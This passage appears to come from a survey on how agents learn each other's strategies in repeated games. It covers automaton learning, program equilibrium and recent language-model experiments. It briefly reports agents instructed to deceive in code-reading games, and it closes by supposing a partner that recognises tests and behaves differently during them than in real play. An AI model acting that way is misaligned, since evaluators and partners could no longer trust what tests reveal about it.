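Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to model players who are uncertain about their own future moves as well as their partner's. Sam's own move can then be evidence about Sally's. Suppose they play the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and Sam believes there is a 0.9 probability that Sally will make the same move as him. He expects a payoff of 2.7 from cooperating that round and 1.3 from defecting. If he treated her move as independent of his, he would expect 1 more from defecting than from cooperating, however likely he thought she was to cooperate.

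Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs arise naturally if players consider simple worlds more probable, because a world with two similar players has a shorter description than one with two different players. They prove that if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, play converges to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player's strategy is nearly optimal given that player's beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the players are. Players can therefore cooperate in ways that no Nash equilibrium of the one-round game permits.

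These players learn to predict the moves that they and their partners actually make. If Sam and Sally both always cooperate, Sam never sees what Sally does when he defects, so his beliefs that she is strict and would have defected too remain untested.

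## What follows for agents that try to learn each other's code?

Sam's access to Sally determines what he can learn about her program. In one unbroken game, he sees one response per round and cannot go back. If he can restart her, he can compare her responses to different moves. If he has her source code, he can compute her response to any history without playing.

### One unbroken game

Even against simple opponents, language models can learn to play better without learning to predict well. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play 50-round games of hide-and-seek. The seeker wins a point when the two moves match, and the hider wins one otherwise. The opponents were algorithms, so the researchers knew the true probability of every move.

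They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on recorded games labelled with good moves, then tested it against an opponent that models how its partner learns. As seeker, its average score improved from −13.5 to 2.3. As hider, it still lost slightly, but its score improved from −14.4 to −1.2. A version that also learned to write out the opponent's strategy improved in both roles. But on six recorded games, its forecasts of the opponent's moves had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have got by always answering "50%".

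This is possible because a player in such a game only needs to know which move is more likely. If Sally plays 1 with probability 0.6, Sam makes the right choice whether he thinks the probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

Xie and colleagues also found that a stronger model, GPT-5.4, was much better at using the opponent's beliefs about its next move than at inferring them. It chose the best move in 96.3% of 54 decisions when they gave it the opponent's true beliefs, compared with 66.7% when it relied on its own estimate.

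Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, asked language models to identify rock-paper-scissors players from records of 100 to 1,000 rounds. A standard statistical method, picking the candidate that makes the record most probable, was right every time. The language models were often wrong, and longer records generally didn't help them. In 41.8% of 282 wrong identifications, the overall frequencies of rock, paper and scissors were within 0.02 of the true ones. For example, a player who cycles through the three moves has the same frequencies as one who picks at random.

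The statistical method had a complete list of candidate programs, and those programs behaved differently in the observed games. If Sam never played 0, the method could not have distinguished a Sally who always plays 1 from one who plays 1 until Sam plays 0.

### Restarts and chosen tests

Suppose Sally is a finite automaton and Sam can restart her as often as he likes. In 1987, Dana Angluin showed how he can find an exact copy of her rule in polynomial time by asking two kinds of question, which Angluin calls membership and equivalence queries:

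- **Membership:** What does Sally play after this history? Sam restarts her, plays the history and looks.
- **Equivalence:** Is this automaton the same player as Sally? A teacher says yes or gives a history after which the two make different moves.

*Learning Automata* (2024) describes the steps of Angluin's method, L\*. Suppose Sally plays 1 until Sam has played 0 twice, then plays 0 forever.

1. Sam looks at her responses to the empty history, 0 and 1. All three are 1, so he proposes "always 1".
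2. The teacher gives him the history 00, after which Sally plays 0.
3. Sam adds 0 and 00 to his table. Sally plays 1 after both the empty history and 0, but one more 0 from Sam changes her response only in the second case. She must therefore have been in two different states, so he adds a column for her response after one more 0.

| History | Sally's response | Her response after one more 0 | State |
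|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | C |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | C |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | C |

The table has three different pairs of responses, so Sam proposes an automaton with three states. The table also shows him where each move leads. From A, for example, a 0 leads to B and a 1 leads back to A. The teacher confirms that this is Sally's rule, and Sam needed her responses to only eleven histories to find it.

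In general, histories with different responses must leave Sally in different states, and every counterexample from the teacher lets Sam find at least one more of her states. If Sally has *n* states, Sam therefore proposes at most *n* − 1 wrong automata.

The teacher supplies much of the information Sam needs to learn Sally's code. If Sally is a combination lock that plays 0 until it opens, Sam starts by proposing "always 0", and the teacher has to answer with a history that opens the lock. Without the teacher, Sam would have to search for the opening sequence himself.

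*Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* replaces the teacher with random moves, for automata in which random play soon visits every state. Sam first makes one long series of random moves, which determines the tests he runs after later restarts. He learns a correct automaton if that first series visited all of Sally's states.

Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how to manage without restarts. They use a *homing sequence*, a series of moves by Sam that lets him work out from Sally's responses which state she ends up in. For example, suppose she has three states, A, B and C, in which she plays 0, 0 and 1. She moves to the next state (from C back to A) when Sam plays 1, and stays where she is when he plays 0. In this case, 1, 1 is a homing sequence.

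| Sally's moves while Sam plays 1, 1 | Her state afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | C |
| 0, 1 | A |
| 1, 0 | B |

Each time Sam sees 0, 0, he knows that Sally is in state C, so he can continue as if he had restarted her there. He doesn't know a homing sequence at first, so he tries one and lengthens it if the same responses later lead to conflicting results, much as Fortnow and Whang's strategy lengthens its test sequence in penny-matching.

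If Sally enters a state she never leaves, a homing sequence can't bring her back to an earlier one. In the L\* example, if Sam can't restart her, he will see only 0s once he has played 0 twice. He can then no longer find out how many 0s it took to cause the change, or what else might have caused it, unless he recorded this earlier.

These guarantees do not extend to all computable players. Restarts give Sam no more information than Gold's identifier had, and that identifier could not identify every *h*-player even though it received the response to every history. With a teacher who could check any program, Sam could easily succeed by proposing every program in turn until the teacher said yes. For automata, a program that has Sally's description can act as the teacher, because two automata with *n* and *m* states that behave differently will do so after some history of fewer than *n* + *m*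 moves. Programs in general have no such limit, and no procedure can decide which of them compute Sally's rule.

### Writing programs to explain behaviour

Recent systems use language models to propose likely programs instead of searching through all of them. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, which gives a language model about 20 steps of an agent's behaviour and uses it to generate up to 30 short Python programs that could explain them. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, treating each program's predictions as correct except for a small chance of error, and combines the predictions of the most probable ones.

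Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid where agents have six possible actions. When agents followed hand-written scripts, ROTE correctly predicted 52% of their next ten actions, compared with 34% for the best language model that predicted actions directly. For human players, the figures were 33% and 18%.

They also moved the scripted agents to a new grid and used the old programs to predict them, without updating the weights. Accuracy fell but remained higher than that of the other methods. This tests predictions of how an agent responds to situations the learner has not seen, which a record of joint play leaves open. But the researchers did not measure payoff or check whether the programs matched the real scripts. In one example, the language model described a patrolling agent as exploring at random.

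*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner run experiments. The targets are 75 programs that language models wrote for five games, including poker and Battlesnake. The learner watches a target play, can write opponents to test it, and must submit a program that makes the same moves. The learner has less access than L\* does, because it can start new games but can't put the target in whatever situation it chooses.

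The score compares the program's moves with the target's in games the learner has not seen, against opponents from the same pool. Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the target. The highest number of near-perfect matches by any model was seven out of 75.

Writing test opponents improved the results in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but sometimes only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average distance from the target fell from 0.16 to 0.15 with these tests. DeepSeek v4 Pro's fell further, from 0.26 to 0.20. Rahmani and colleagues found that stronger models designed more informative opponents, while weaker ones often submitted an opponent that did nothing. GPT-5.5's average distance also fell, from 0.12 to 0.08, when it used more reasoning effort with the same tools.

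The recovered programs were useful even when they were wrong in places. In a separate tournament, models wrote strategies to beat a target after seeing either the rules alone, the recovered program or the target's real code. Each model won more often with the recovered program than with the rules alone, and more often still with the real code. Models that did badly with the rules alone gained the most.

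### Programs that read each other

When Sally can read Sam's source code, the text of his program can affect her move even if his own move stays the same. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which players submit programs that can read each other. Each program is both a set of instructions and a text that can be compared with other programs. In a *program equilibrium*, no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

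In a single round of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4. Without access to the other's code, each player does better by defecting. Tennenholtz's solution is for both to submit this program: "Cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of this one, and defect otherwise."

Sam and Sally then both cooperate and earn 3. If Sam submits anything else, Sally defects, so he earns at most 1. Kleene's recursion theorem allows the program to refer to its own text, and the program always returns a move because it only compares two files.

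Sally doesn't have to understand Sam's program to cooperate with him, but the two players must submit exactly the same text. If Sam adds a blank space, the programs defect against each other, even though both compute the same rule as before on every other input. Such padding would make no difference in a game where players see only moves.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with simulation. Suppose Sally's program cooperates outright with probability 0.1. Otherwise it simulates Sam's program playing against hers and copies Sam's move. If Sam uses the same method, the two programs may simulate each other in a long chain. Each level ends the chain with probability 0.1, so the chain stops with probability 1, after ten levels on average. The last program simulated cooperates, and all the others copy that move.

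If Sam always defects, Sally cooperates with probability only 0.1, so his expected payoff is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, less than the 3 he would earn by cooperating. Blank spaces in the code no longer matter. Reflective oracles also let programs predict each other, but this method runs on an ordinary computer, and they do not.

Simulation can't always replace text comparison. *Program equilibrium* contains a general theorem about which outcomes programs can sustain by reading each other's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs that rely on simulation can't achieve all of these outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

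### Questions that code does not settle

Sam can work out any particular move by reading Sally's code, but he can't answer some questions about her whole rule. Let P be any program, and suppose that after a history of *n* moves Sally runs P for *n* steps, then plays 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't.

Sally is a total player, and Sam can read all of her code. She always plays 0 if P runs forever, and otherwise she eventually switches to 1 for good. A procedure that could determine from any total player's code whether it always plays 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For the same reason, no procedure can determine in every case whether "always 0" would coordinate with Sam's partner.

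A similar argument proves Rice's theorem for any property that some computable functions have and others lack. Suppose some program Q has the property and a program that never halts lacks it. We can write a program that runs P and then, if P halts, does what Q does. This program has the property exactly when P halts, so any procedure that decides the property would also decide whether P halts. If the program that never halts has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property.

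The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all programs, so Sam may still be able to prove what he needs about Sally's particular program. He can also settle the question for restricted classes of programs. If Sam is an automaton with 10 states and Sally is one with 20, they can be in only 200 combinations of states, so they start to repeat themselves within 200 rounds. They coordinate if and only if the repeating part contains no misses.

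### Language models that read strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand strategies from their code. They showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right for 87.6% of the programs, and for 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced all names with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

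Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from finding the answer here, because we can run the program for ten rounds. The test covers only one path of play. "Always cooperate", tit-for-tat and the strategy that punishes a defection forever all cooperate for ten rounds against this partner, so the correct answer is the same for all three. A model could get them all right without knowing how any of them responds to a defection.

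In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play each other. After each ten-round match, the agents saw their opponent's code and could rewrite their own. Their programs could also read the opponent's current code during play. The programs did this most in the first match and much less afterwards, as the agents adapted between matches instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple versions of tit-for-tat, and those told to deceive did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

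Human programmers had similar trouble using code directly. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing programs was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

The recent experiments measured different things, and none of them tested whether a learner had recovered the text of a hidden program.

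| | Learner's access | Prediction of moves | Payoff | Recovery of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Play or recorded games | In familiar kinds of game | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Recorded games | In continuations of those games | No | Choice from a fixed list |
| Jha and colleagues | About 20 observed steps | In the same and in new grids | No | No |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Observed games and chosen opponents | In unseen games with the same pool of opponents | Yes | Only through similar moves |
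| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Source code | On one ten-round path | Yes, in a separate experiment | Not needed |

### How much the worst case matters

Good joint play is weak evidence of how a partner will act in situations that have not come up. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention agents that negotiate supply contracts for a company. If such an agent has handled 10,000 small orders well, its record is consistent with many rules that agree on small orders but differ on a very large one. Rahmani and colleagues similarly note that their own score averages over the situations that came up, and that rare situations may matter much more.

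However, the impossibility theorems apply to classes that contain a player for every computable sequence, and real agents come from much smaller classes. The targets in *RevengeBench* have between 29 and 443 lines of code. Suppose Sam knows that Sally's program has at most 10,000 characters from an alphabet of 128, and that she plays 0 if it hasn't produced an output within a fixed number of steps. Her program is then one of a finite list of total players, so the class is both learnable and identifiable. Sam would miss at most 70,000 times if he used the halving algorithm.

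Limiting the length of Sally's program makes learning it possible in principle, but the list of candidate programs is still too long for any computer to work through. Even a short program can be too hard to predict in a reasonable time, as pseudo-random functions show. Sam therefore needs a reason to expect that Sally's program is among the few he can check.

A language model that has seen many strategies can suggest programs that people and other models tend to write, and two agents that learned the same conventions from shared training data may behave almost like copies, which always coordinate. But this familiarity can mislead Sam if Sally plays tit-for-tat with one unusual exception. He will consider plain tit-for-tat more likely from the start, and he will see no evidence against it until the exception comes up.

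Restarts are a more direct remedy. If Sam can run a copy of an *h*-player, he can open with 0 against the copy and still open with 1 in the real game. He can't identify *h* this way, but he can see which opening is safe without committing his actual partner to anything. This works only if the copy behaves as Sally would in the real game. The targets in *RevengeBench* were fixed programs that did not adapt to the tests or try to hide their strategies. A partner that can recognise a test could follow one rule during tests and another in the real game.
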